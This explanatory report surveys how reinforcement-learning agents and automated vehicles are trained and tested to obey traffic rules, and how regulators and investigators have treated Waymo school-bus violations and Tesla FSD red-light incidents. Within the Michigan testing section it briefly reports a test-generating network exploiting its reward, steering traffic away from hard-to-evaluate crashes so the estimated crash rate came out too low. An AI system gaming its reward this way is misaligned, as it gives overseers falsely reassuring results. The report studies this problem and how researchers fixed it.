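where R is the ordinary reward and the sum adds up the penalties rᵢ for the norms that the agent violates in that step. To detect violations that depend on the order of events, the program turns each formula into a small automaton, a device that keeps track of what has happened so far. For a stop sign, it would record whether the car has stopped yet. If the car drives on without stopping, the program subtracts the penalty and resets the automaton so that it can detect the next violation. The agent sees the automaton's state along with its surroundings, so it can learn what it still has to do.

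A permission is a separate formula that exempts the agent from a norm under certain conditions. If a norm bans crossing on red and a permission allows turning right when the way is clear, a car is not penalized for making that turn or for waiting. This matches Article 38 better than LawBreaker's formula does.

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, a paper by Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler for the 2026 KR conference on knowledge representation, combines these bolts with neural networks. The researchers tested the combination in the video game Pac-Man, not in traffic. The player normally earns extra points by eating ghosts that are temporarily vulnerable, and the researchers imposed rules about which ghosts the agent could eat. They trained agents with a deep Q-learner and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly.

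Without norms, the agents ate about 3.7 ghosts per game. When eating ghosts was forbidden, the Q-learner ate about one ghost every 110 games and the PPO agent about one every 210. The Q-learner's score fell from 1,490 to 869, but its win rate rose from 84 to 93 per cent.

The researchers then permitted the agents to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. The Q-learner ate 1.9 blue ghosts per game, about as many as without norms, so it had learned the exception. The PPO agent ate only 0.7, probably because it had trouble telling the ghosts apart. It also ate fewer forbidden ghosts than the Q-learner, so counting only violations would make it look like the better learner. Violation counts were also misleading for the Ghent group's false red-light rule.

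Conflicting norms were harder for the agents. One norm required the agent to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, and a weaker one forbade eating any ghosts. The PPO agent broke the stronger norm in about 4 per cent of games and ate roughly one ghost per game, which is close to the intended compromise. The Q-learner broke the stronger norm in 41 per cent of games and won only 18 per cent. Agents that had to learn from the game's images did not find good policies when the norms conflicted.

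The game reported exactly which ghost the agent had eaten, but a car would have to rely on its perception system. Neufeld and colleagues name automated driving as future work.

### Can a formula capture the law?

Prakken (2017), in *On the problem of making autonomous vehicles conform to traffic law*, examines Dutch traffic law and identifies several features that make it hard to translate into fixed rules. Laws have exceptions, conflict with each other, change over time and take common sense to apply. Many of their terms are vague or have an open texture, meaning that nobody can settle in advance how they apply to every new case.

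Article 38 illustrates most of these difficulties. It lists one exception to the ban on passing a red light, but a police officer can create another by waving a driver through. A programmer who adds that exception still has to decide what happens if an ambulance comes the other way. The term "hindering" is also vague. People could reasonably disagree about whether a driver hindered a pedestrian who slowed down slightly to let the car turn, and a limit of five metres does not settle the question.

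This objection is weaker against testing than against training. A tester can concentrate on clear cases, such as a car that drives straight through a red light with no one directing traffic, which breaks the law on any reading of "hinder". But an agent that loses points only when a pedestrian is within five metres has an incentive to pass at 5.1 metres. Training therefore pushes the agent towards borderline cases, where a fixed distance is a poor substitute for the word "hinder".

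One reply to the problem of conflicts is to rank the rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a system that they used on the cars of nuTonomy, a developer of automated vehicles. Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly a possible outcome violates it, and the rules have an order of priority. Take these four rules, from most to least important:

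1. Do not collide.
2. Do not block the road for more than a minute.
3. Do not cross a solid line.
4. Arrive quickly.

When a fallen tree blocks the lane, the car has to break the second or the third rule, so it crosses the line once the oncoming lane is clear. When there is no tree, the car can satisfy the first three rules, so it stays in its lane no matter how much time crossing would save. Under the SYMPLEX penalties, saving enough time would have justified crossing illegally. But the ranking works only because someone thought to include the second rule, without which the car would wait behind the tree forever.

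Strict ranking also fails when outcomes are uncertain. Neufeld and colleagues point out that a car whose top priority is to avoid collisions would never leave the garage, because every trip carries some risk. They replace the strict order with weights. For example, a completed trip might be worth 1 point and avoiding a collision b points, with a collision risk of 1 in 1,000 per trip. Driving then loses b/1,000 points in expected safety and gains about 1, so the car leaves the garage if b is below about 1,000. This makes the car useful again, but someone has to choose b and so decide how much collision risk a completed trip justifies.

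Defeasible deontic logic, a logic of duties, prohibitions and permissions, can directly express norms that other norms can override. Article 38 would become a rule that forbids passing on red and a stronger rule that permits a right turn when it hinders nobody. To account for a police officer's signals, the programmer would add a still stronger rule and leave the first two unchanged. With an ordinary formula, the programmer would have to rewrite the original conditions for every new exception.

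*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a system of this kind by Bhuiyan, who encoded the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, and tested in simulated scenes whether the program could tell when overtaking was safe. The logic determines which rule prevails, but "safe" is as open to interpretation as "hinder". Bhuiyan relied on human experts to judge the program's answers.

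## Two simulation-based systems tried on physical vehicles

Tools such as LawBreaker provoke failures on purpose, so they can't show how often driving software would fail in ordinary traffic. Feng, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan used SUMO to estimate how often an automated car would crash, then made such estimates with a physical car on two test tracks (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, 2023). They trained the simulated cars around the test vehicle. In November 2022, a research consortium called CIRCLES used controllers meant to smooth traffic to drive about 100 real cars among other real cars on a motorway in Nashville.

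### Forty-three crashes

Feng and colleagues put the crash rate of American drivers at about 1.9 per million miles, or slightly more than one per million kilometres. Suppose an automated car crashes exactly once per million kilometres. In a simulator that reproduces ordinary traffic, a tester can only let the car drive and count. The precision of the result depends on the number of crashes, N. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends by a fraction of about 1.96/√N on either side of the estimate, so to get within 30 per cent the tester needs

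1.96/√N = 0.3, which gives N = (1.96/0.3)² ≈ 43

Recording 43 crashes takes about 43 million kilometres of driving. Halving the uncertainty in the crash rate takes four times that distance, and the count may have to start again with each new version of the software. Almost all of the driving is uneventful and adds very little information.

### Making danger common and counting it less

Importance sampling gets round this by making dangerous manoeuvres more frequent and then giving each crash less weight. The estimate is

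P(crash) ≈ (1/n) Σ c(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of test drives, and xᵢ is what happened in drive i, including every manoeuvre by the other cars. The value of c is 1 if the test car crashed and 0 if it didn't. p is the probability of xᵢ in natural traffic, and q is its probability in the altered traffic that the tester runs.

Suppose another driver cuts in front of the test car in one of every 10,000 drives, and one cut-in in ten ends in a crash. The true rate is one crash per 100,000 drives. The tester raises the frequency of cut-ins to one in 100, so 100,000 altered drives produce about 1,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. The tester then gives each crash a weight of 0.0001/0.01, or 0.01. The weighted total is still one crash per 100,000 drives, but it is estimated from about 100 crashes instead of one.

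Real traffic is harder because the weight of a drive is the product of the ratios for every manoeuvre in it. If the tester doubled the probability of 20 manoeuvres, a drive that contained all of them would have a weight of about one in a million, while other drives would have weights above 1, and a few heavy drives would dominate the average. Feng and colleagues therefore let nearly all the traffic behave naturally. At each moment, a formula identifies the vehicle that most endangers the test car and the manoeuvre that would increase the danger. A neural network sets only the probability, between 0.001 and 0.999, that the vehicle carries out that manoeuvre.

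### A network that could hide crashes

The researchers trained this network by reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because in most recorded moments nothing the other cars do affects the chance of a crash. "Dense" reinforcement learning deletes those moments from the training data and joins up the critical ones that remain. In a preliminary experiment, where the network received 20 points whenever the test car crashed, the method discarded 99.3 per cent of time steps and 80.5 per cent of whole drives. The network learned to cause crashes, whereas an otherwise identical one trained on all the data made no progress.

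Feng and colleagues derived the network's reward from the uncertainty of the rate estimate. A drive scores zero if there is no crash and below zero if there is one, with a larger penalty for a crash with a larger weight. The network scores best when the crashes that matter most in natural traffic are frequent in the altered traffic, since that keeps their weights small. Rewarding crashes would be no good for estimating a rate, because the network would learn to make attacks that hardly any real driver would make, and those have tiny weights.

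A network that collects its own training data can exploit this reward, avoiding losses by steering the traffic away from crashes that are hard to evaluate. When the researchers let the network collect its own data, crashes became more frequent during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. The merging car that stopped on the ramp failed in much the same way. The researchers solved the problem by collecting the training data with a fixed policy that carried out the dangerous manoeuvre 1 per cent of the time, whatever the network had learned.

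### How well the estimates agreed

The basic test simulated 400-metre drives on a two-lane motorway. The test car crashed 1.58 times per 10 million drives in natural traffic and 3.2 times per 1,000 in the altered traffic, about 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the test, as did the distributions of crash types, impact speeds and near misses.

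The comparison was moderately precise. Feng and colleagues ran 234 million drives in natural traffic. At the measured rate, that gives only about 37 crashes, so the 90 per cent interval extends roughly 27 per cent either side of the estimate. The comparison could have missed an error of a fifth in the total, and a much larger one in any single type of crash.

The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent at 90 per cent confidence. In natural traffic, this precision requires observing about 30 crashes.

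| Setting | Natural traffic | Altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated motorway, two lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated motorway, three lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Physical car, motorway track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
| Physical car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

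Without retraining, the network also produced an accurate estimate for a second driving model it had not trained with, about 1,000 times faster than natural traffic did.

### A real car among virtual ones

The physical car was a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running Autoware, an open-source driving system. It drove on a four-kilometre motorway loop at the American Center for Mobility and on the streets of Mcity, the university's test track. SUMO simulated traffic on a digital copy of each track. Roadside radio units sent the positions of the virtual cars to the Lincoln and returned the Lincoln's position to SUMO, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The Lincoln therefore braked for vehicles that existed only in the simulation and could collide with them without damage.

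SUMO's default drivers don't crash, so Feng and colleagues rewrote and recompiled parts of SUMO's code. In their version, each driver picks a manoeuvre every tenth of a second from a probability distribution based on recordings from two University of Michigan driving programmes. They used TraCI to insert the dangerous manoeuvres and keep the simulation synchronised with the track.

The track tests added real brakes, steering, computers and communication delay, all of which can cause crashes that a simulation misses. They did not test whether the car could detect other vehicles. The researchers drew the virtual cars into the Lincoln's camera image, but the driving software got their positions by radio.

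The speed-up on the tracks was also about 100 times greater than in simulation, mainly because the researchers used simpler driver models. With the models based on recordings, even the accelerated test would have taken around 10,000 laps, so for the tracks they switched to randomised versions of the Intelligent Driver Model and of MOBIL, a standard formula for lane changes. The 156 tests on the motorway track therefore estimate how often the Lincoln would crash among drivers who follow those formulas.

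Nobody could check that figure by plain counting, because 25 million laps of four kilometres come to 100 million kilometres. Only the simulations provide evidence that weighted and unweighted estimates agree.

### Errors in the assumed drivers

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average the estimates match the results of their natural-traffic simulation. Whether they also match results on a real road depends on p, which comes from a model of how people drive.

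In the example above, the tester assumed one cut-in per 10,000 drives. If real drivers cut in three times as often, every weight is a third of what it should be and so is the estimated crash rate. Running more tests only narrows the interval around the wrong figure. Errors can also multiply, so if a crash takes three unlikely manoeuvres in a row and the model makes each half as likely as it should be, the estimate for that type of crash is an eighth of the true rate. Dangerous manoeuvres matter most, but they are rare in any recording of ordinary driving, so the model's probabilities for them are the least certain.

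A manoeuvre with zero probability in the model has a weight of zero, so it cannot affect the estimate however much testing is done. The simulated drivers in the motorway experiments could brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. People in an emergency can brake about twice as hard, so the test car never had to react to braking that severe. The experiments also left out bad weather and roadworks. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal test would include such conditions, and suggest collecting more data to extend the method to them.

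Plain simulation has the same weakness, because its estimate also depends on how the simulated drivers behave. Importance sampling reaches the same estimate much sooner, which makes it easier to mistake a precise estimate for an accurate one.

### TeraSim

The Michigan group then built a more general traffic simulator, described in *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025). It uses SUMO for traffic lights, road networks and traffic flow, and can exchange data with CARLA and Autoware. It adds dangerous events, called adversities, each with a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, an adversity might give a driver some probability of causing a rear-end collision whenever a vehicle within 20 metres ahead is at least 5 metres per second slower.

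Unlike SUMO's default traffic, TeraSim's includes people who break rules, such as pedestrians who run across on red and drivers who fail to give way. The designers adjust the probabilities so that the overall number and mix of accidents match crash statistics. This is a clear improvement on relying only on recordings of normal driving, but it can't guarantee that each manoeuvre is right, because too many careless lane changes and too few distracted drivers could still add up to the correct total.

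Sun and colleagues used TeraSim to test the part of Autoware that plans the car's movements, in about 6,000 runs that took 936 hours. They estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The software received the true positions of everything around it and the true state of the traffic lights, so poor detection can't explain the result. However, the human rate comes from real roads and Autoware's from a simulation, so the ratio's accuracy depends on how closely the simulation matches real roads.

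One of the crashes shows why a crash rate is a poor measure of obedience to rules. A simulated car cut in front of the Autoware car, which braked hard and stopped. When the way was clear, it pulled away very slowly, and the driver behind ran into it. Sun and colleagues do not consider the Autoware car the main cause, but suggest it should have accelerated sooner or avoided coming to a full stop. The crash rate includes this collision no matter who was to blame, but it does not include a car running a red light at an empty junction.

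### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

On a busy motorway, one driver brakes a little, the next brakes slightly harder, and some way back the traffic stops. These stop-and-go waves waste fuel. A car can damp a wave by keeping a steady speed instead of copying the car ahead. Suppose the car ahead alternates between 30 seconds at 5 metres per second and 30 seconds at 15. If the next car holds a steady 10 metres per second, the gap between them shrinks by 150 metres in each slow phase and grows by the same distance in each fast one. Drivers behind the steady car can then keep a steady speed too. But the steady car needs at least 150 metres of room at the start of each slow phase, and other drivers may move into a gap that long.

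The CIRCLES trial tried this with about 100 cars. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), more than 60 researchers took part, from the University of California, Berkeley, Rutgers University–Camden, Temple, Vanderbilt and elsewhere. Almost 300 cameras on roadside poles at the site record more than 150,000 vehicles a day. The cameras on each pole cover 500 feet, so those on the 40-odd poles cover at least six kilometres of motorway.

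*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) credits Jang and colleagues with putting reinforcement learning controllers on the 100 vehicles, and calls the trial the largest field test of automated vehicles for smoothing traffic. Smoothing does not require learning, however. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) instead writes out the control rule. Smoother traffic would therefore be evidence that driving steadily helps, but not necessarily that training a network to do it is useful.

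Members of the consortium had worked with Flow, the SUMO extension in which the merging car learned to stop. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) avoided a large traffic simulator because it would have needed careful tuning. Instead, they replayed recordings of real drives on Interstate 24 in a single-lane simulation and trained their controller to save energy. The controller received the speed and distance of the car in front, which most recent cars can measure, and information about traffic further ahead.

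Replaying a recording suits this task better than it suits a junction. A wave reaches a car from the front, and in a single lane a driver has little reason to react to the car behind, so the recorded lead car can realistically repeat its original drive. The cars behind the controlled car do react to it, so a simulation has to model them. A second lane would also let drivers enter the long gap. Lichtlé and colleagues later added lane changes to the simulation and removed the information about distant traffic. They report that the controller handled both changes.

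In simulation, controlling 4 per cent of vehicles cut fuel use by more than 15 per cent on drives with many stop-and-go waves, but the trial did not measure this saving. At 4 per cent, 100 controlled cars are enough for 2,500 vehicles, a small fraction of the daily traffic, so the organisers had to plan how to get enough of the controlled cars onto the same stretch of road at the same time.

A saving is harder to measure on the road than in a simulation, where researchers can run the same recording with and without the controller. They can't repeat a morning on Interstate 24, and a comparison with another morning also picks up differences in weather, accidents and the number of cars. The cameras record the surrounding vehicles as well as the controlled ones, so researchers can look for an effect on the drivers behind.

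### Getting results to carry over

Both groups used recorded driving to make their simulations more realistic. The Michigan group used it to set how often simulated drivers take each action, then ran the complete driving system on a physical car. Lichtlé and colleagues used recordings from the motorway where the trial took place and chose inputs that ordinary cars can supply.

Another approach is to make a policy less sensitive to differences between simulation and reality. *Field Deployment* describes an earlier experiment in which Jang and colleagues ran policies trained in simulation on a scaled testbed, without further training. At a roundabout, a policy trained with random noise in its observations and actions cut travel time by 5 per cent compared with one trained without noise. Chalaki and colleagues then did better by training against an adversary that chose the disturbances.

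Neither the Michigan tests nor the Nashville trial examined whether an agent had learned a traffic rule. In Michigan, the researchers took the Lincoln's planning program as given and counted the car's crashes. The smoothing controllers in Nashville learned to save energy, and they chose only a speed. Such a controller may keep a gap longer than the recommended two seconds, but it does so because that gap saves fuel. If a shorter gap saved more, the same training would favour it unless another part of the system prevented that.

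### What regulators ask of a simulation

Regulators have begun to specify when they will accept simulation as evidence. On 24 June 2026, the vehicle-regulation forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted a global framework for automated driving systems, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It consists of Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and a matching UN Regulation, because the countries involved belong to two different treaties. The older treaty, from 1958, allows a vehicle produced in one member country to be sold in the others without further checks, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United States, Canada and China are not parties to it.

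The UN Regulation, provisionally No. 185, is not yet in force. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the treaty's 62 members have six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them, meaning at least 13, object. It would then take effect immediately, which the secretary of the working party that drafted the rules expects to happen in January 2027.

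Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft framework, explains that a manufacturer has to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The framework does not set a maximum crash rate. An estimate like the Michigan group's could be part of the safety case but could not replace it. *ADS* (2026), from the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, lists virtual, track and real-road tests as requirements of the proposed global regulation. Manufacturers also have to run a safety management system and keep monitoring vehicles after they go on sale.

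A simulation must pass a credibility assessment to be used among these tests. The assessment examines whether the simulation is good enough for the manufacturer's use of it. Such assessments predate the new framework. UNECE's regulation on driver assistance, published in the European Union's legal database, EUR-Lex, has an annex of principles for assessing the credibility of a "virtual toolchain", the set of programs used for simulated tests. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has issued technical guidance on the same question. For fully automated driving, negotiators were already turning UNECE's guidelines into draft provisions on credibility in July 2024, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

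A late amendment to the global regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs dates to 10 June 2026, requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. The text put to the vote that month included the amendment, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

For the Michigan track tests, such a document would have to state that the other drivers followed simplified formulas and that the car received their positions by radio. An assessor could then accept the tests as evidence of how the car plans its movements, but not of how well it detects its surroundings. For a controller trained in a single-lane simulation, the document would have to list the absence of lane changes as a limitation or cite separate tests that include them.

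The same principle applies to the tests that assessors use to confirm a manufacturer's claims. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed wording for the UN Regulation that would allow these tests to be virtual too, but according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, virtual tests are expected to stay within the scope and capability of the toolchain. If a simulator can't model a slippery road, an assessor checking a claim about braking on ice will have to test it on a track.

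How strictly authorities apply all this will depend partly on a separate guidance document. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft that advises on what evidence to provide and is meant to get manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies to interpret the requirements the same way. Its drafters expected to restructure it before submitting it to the working party's September 2026 session.

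## Automated vehicles that broke traffic rules on public roads

Automated cars on public roads meet situations their tests didn't cover, and bus cameras, police officers and regulators record some of what the cars do. The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has investigated two possible patterns of rule-breaking. In one, driverless taxis run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, drove past school buses that had stopped for children. In the other, Tesla cars ran red lights or drove in the wrong lane while Tesla's driver-assistance software was engaged.

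The two systems differ in who has to obey the law. Waymo's cars are Level 4 on the scale set by SAE International, an engineering standards body, which means the car does all the driving within a restricted area and nobody has to be ready to take over. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Level 2. The software steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person has to watch the road throughout and remains responsible for obeying traffic law. When a driverless Waymo illegally passes a school bus, there is no driver who could have prevented it. When a Tesla runs a red light with FSD engaged, the software made the move, and the driver either failed to stop it or had no time to.

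### Four places to fail

An automated car that runs a red light may have failed in any of four ways. Its software may not have detected the light, or may have misclassified red as green. It may have detected a red light but not recognised that the light applied to the car's lane. It may have registered that the car had to stop but given something else higher priority. Or it may have selected a stop but braked too late.

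All four cases could look much the same in a bystander's video, but they need very different fixes. Better cameras won't help if the car detects the red light but gives it too little weight, and if the car mistakes red for green, the problem will remain even with a heavier penalty for crossing on red.

### A courtesy that overrode the law

An American school bus signals a stop with flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out from its left side. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped.

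Waymo's recall filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains why its cars sometimes yielded to a school bus but then drove on while the bus's signals were still active. The cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes classified a car yielding to a school bus as obstructing that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

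By this account, the car had detected the bus, had recognised that it should yield, and was able to brake, but it followed the wrong one of two conflicting rules. It moved out of the way, as it would for a priority vehicle, when it should have stayed put for a school bus. It also wrongly assumed that the bus was trying to move, although a bus with its stop arm out is staying where it is. Waymo changed the ranking of the rules so that its cars no longer put moving out of the way above waiting for a bus with active signals. The rulebooks that nuTonomy used on its cars express that kind of priority directly.

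The feature was already in the cars and had caused no known problem of this kind until the prediction software changed. Engineers who tested only how well the new predictions matched other vehicles' movements might have missed the problem.

Through its monitoring, Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo rolled out a software fix between 5 and 17 November. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles that all already had the new software. It knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

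### The side street in Atlanta

NHTSA had opened its investigation on 17 October because of a media report about one incident in Atlanta, also on 22 September. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo with no safety operator aboard came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus. It stopped, then steered around the front of the bus while students were getting off nearby. It passed the arm that keeps children from walking close to the bumper, then drove the length of the bus's left side, past the stop arm.

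Waymo explained this incident differently. Its spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2025) that the car had approached from an angle where the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, and that it kept a safe distance from the children. On this account, the car failed to detect the signals. That is plausible for the first part of the manoeuvre, since the stop arm is on the far side of the bus from that side street. But the car kept going after it had rounded the front of the bus, when the stop arm should have been ahead of it.

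The recall filing does not specify whether the Atlanta incident is the first known case, which occurred on the same date. In one description the car slowed to 5 miles per hour, and in the other it stopped. So the Atlanta car may have failed to detect the signals, or it may have detected them and determined that it was blocking the way.

### Violations after the repair

Most of the known incidents happened in Austin, where the school district's buses carry cameras that film cars passing the stop arm. The district wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents and asked it to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of these happened after Waymo sent a letter on 5 November reassuring the district about its software updates. Waymo only began rolling out the updates that day, so some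 of those five cars may still have had the old software.

Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at those times and whether it planned a recall. Waymo agreed to the recall but would not suspend service. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

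Waymo had at least four more violations in Austin between the update and late January 2026, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis*. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gives totals of 23 violations for Austin and nine for Atlanta since May 2025, while a Reuters story from November 2026 still gives 19 and six. If any of the nine Atlanta violations happened before the August release, the fault that Waymo described could not have caused them.

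In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the repair complete (Reuters, in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

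Both statements can be true, because the later violations may have fallen mainly between November and March. The repair may still have reduced violations even if most came after it. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about nine weeks before the roll-out of the repair finished, whereas the period since then covers most of a school year and the start of another. Suppose there were 10 violations in those nine weeks and 15 in the next 35 school weeks. Sixty per cent would then have come after the repair, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 1.1 to 0.4. The real totals are not public because NHTSA marked them as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the filing.

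A lower rate would not explain why cars with the new ranking passed buses at all, which is the subject of the query. As of mid-November 2026, NHTSA had not answered that question. The query could end with a demand for a further recall.

### A question to Michigan

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, has published a detailed account of one later incident. The board has no enforcement power, but companies typically adopt its recommendations (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*).

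On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped in the right-hand lane of an undivided road with its red lights on and its stop arms out. A Waymo with nobody inside, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), gives these details but not yet a probable cause.

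This failure seems different from the one in the recall. The car had stopped, and nothing in the report suggests that its software was trying to avoid blocking the bus. The software could not determine whether the rule applied, and the assistant gave it a wrong answer. The report does not explain why the software couldn't settle the question itself, or whether the assistant had a poor view, misread the picture or misunderstood the question. A better ranking of norms would not have helped, because the car would still have treated the signals as inactive and driven on.

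Nearby drivers also broke the rule. Before the Waymo moved, three cars overtook the bus in the lane beside it and a fourth passed in the opposite direction. The car behind the Waymo then followed it past the bus, so five of the six vehicles that passed were ordinary passenger vehicles. An agent that inferred its norms from the traffic on that street that morning would have learned that stopping for a stop arm is optional.

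A month earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had told Waymo to describe the criteria by which the software or a remote assistant decides that a car may proceed despite a stopped school bus. NHTSA also asked how the cars detect such buses and how Waymo checks that the cars obey signals mounted on a bus.

### Red lights with a driver in the seat

NHTSA opened the Tesla investigation on 7 October 2025. It covers an estimated 2.9 million vehicles equipped with FSD. The agency started with 58 incident reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). The reports fall into three groups, which overlap because some complaints describe more than one failure:

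| Alleged behaviour with FSD engaged | Complaints | Crash reports from the company | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going through a red light, or not staying stopped for it | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering the opposing lane, crossing a double yellow line or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

By early December NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. These are allegations, many of them from owners. Calculating a rate would require the distance driven, which the agency asked Tesla to provide.

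Some of the drivers alleged that the software failed to detect the light correctly or showed the wrong colour on the car's display, which would be a failure of perception. But in at least some of the crashes, the car seems to have stopped completely and then driven into the junction on red, so braking was not the problem. The software may have mistaken another lane's green light for its own, which would be a failure of recognition, or its view of the light may have changed. It may also have correctly identified the light as red and driven on anyway. The opening document does not specify which of these happened.

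Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. This suggests a local cause, such as the position of the lights or a map error, more than a general tendency to run red lights. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since taken action at that junction.

Tesla says FSD requires a fully attentive driver at all times. NHTSA accepts that the driver remains responsible, so its investigation focuses on whether the software's actions leave the driver enough time and warning to intervene. A driver whose car has stopped properly at a red light has little reason to keep a foot over the brake. If the car then pulls away, the driver has to notice, understand and react before it reaches the cross traffic. A car accelerating from rest at 2 metres per second squared covers 4 metres in the first two seconds and 9 metres in the first three.

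For every crash, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks Tesla for a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline has to show how the software interpreted the signals and markings, whether that interpretation was accurate, and whether it conflicted with the map. It also has to include the movement the software planned, what it told the driver, and what the driver did with the pedals and steering wheel. This information makes it possible to tell whether a car that ran a red light recognized it and planned to drive on anyway, or logged it as green because it misread the light or picked the wrong one.

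In January 2026, NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 February to answer some of the agency's questions, including those on mileage. NHTSA announced no finding or recall in the documents from that stage of the case.

Tesla also runs a smaller fleet of Robotaxis, which use a separate automated driving system. In October 2026 NHTSA began to review a petitioner's claim that these cars speed in active school zones. The agency estimates the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* reports that the petitioner cites three videos from social media and that NHTSA must decide by about 21 January 2027 whether to open a formal investigation.

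### What the documents establish

| Incident | Established or stated by the company | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, the recalled fault | The car yielded, then chose to drive on (Waymo's account) | Whether it explains every violation before the repair |
| Waymo, Atlanta | The car stopped first, so it could brake | Seeing, as Waymo claims, or choosing |
| Waymo, Austin, 12 January | The car stopped and asked; a person wrongly said the signals were inactive | Why the software was unsure and why the person was wrong |
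| Waymo, other violations after the repair | They happened | All four points |
| Tesla, red lights | Some cars apparently stopped before driving on | Seeing, recognising or choosing |
| Tesla, wrong lanes | Owners and crash reports allege them | All four points, and whether the driver could have intervened |

No document in either case reports that a vehicle decided to stop and then failed to do so. The difficult part of these rules is therefore recognizing when a stop is required and deciding to make it.

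### What a test with a known traffic light can examine

A simulator such as SUMO gives the agent the true colour of the traffic light, so the agent cannot misperceive it. If the program also reports which light governs the car's lane, the agent has little left to recognise. The simulation then tests mainly whether the agent decides to stop and, to the extent that it models braking, whether the car stops in time.

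Such a test could therefore have caught the fault behind Waymo's recall. The tester would need a bus that stops with its signals on, perhaps another priority vehicle behind it, and a car running the complete decision software, including its predictions. A check only for whether the car stopped for the bus would have passed many of these drives, since the cars often stopped and then left too early. The formula used as the pass criterion has to require the car to stay stopped until the signals go off, which the temporal logic used for checking traffic law can express.

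To think of this test before the recall, someone would have had to suspect that a courtesy towards buses could lead a vehicle to break the law about school buses. A random search of traffic scenes might also have found the problem, but only if the scenes included school buses with working stop arms.

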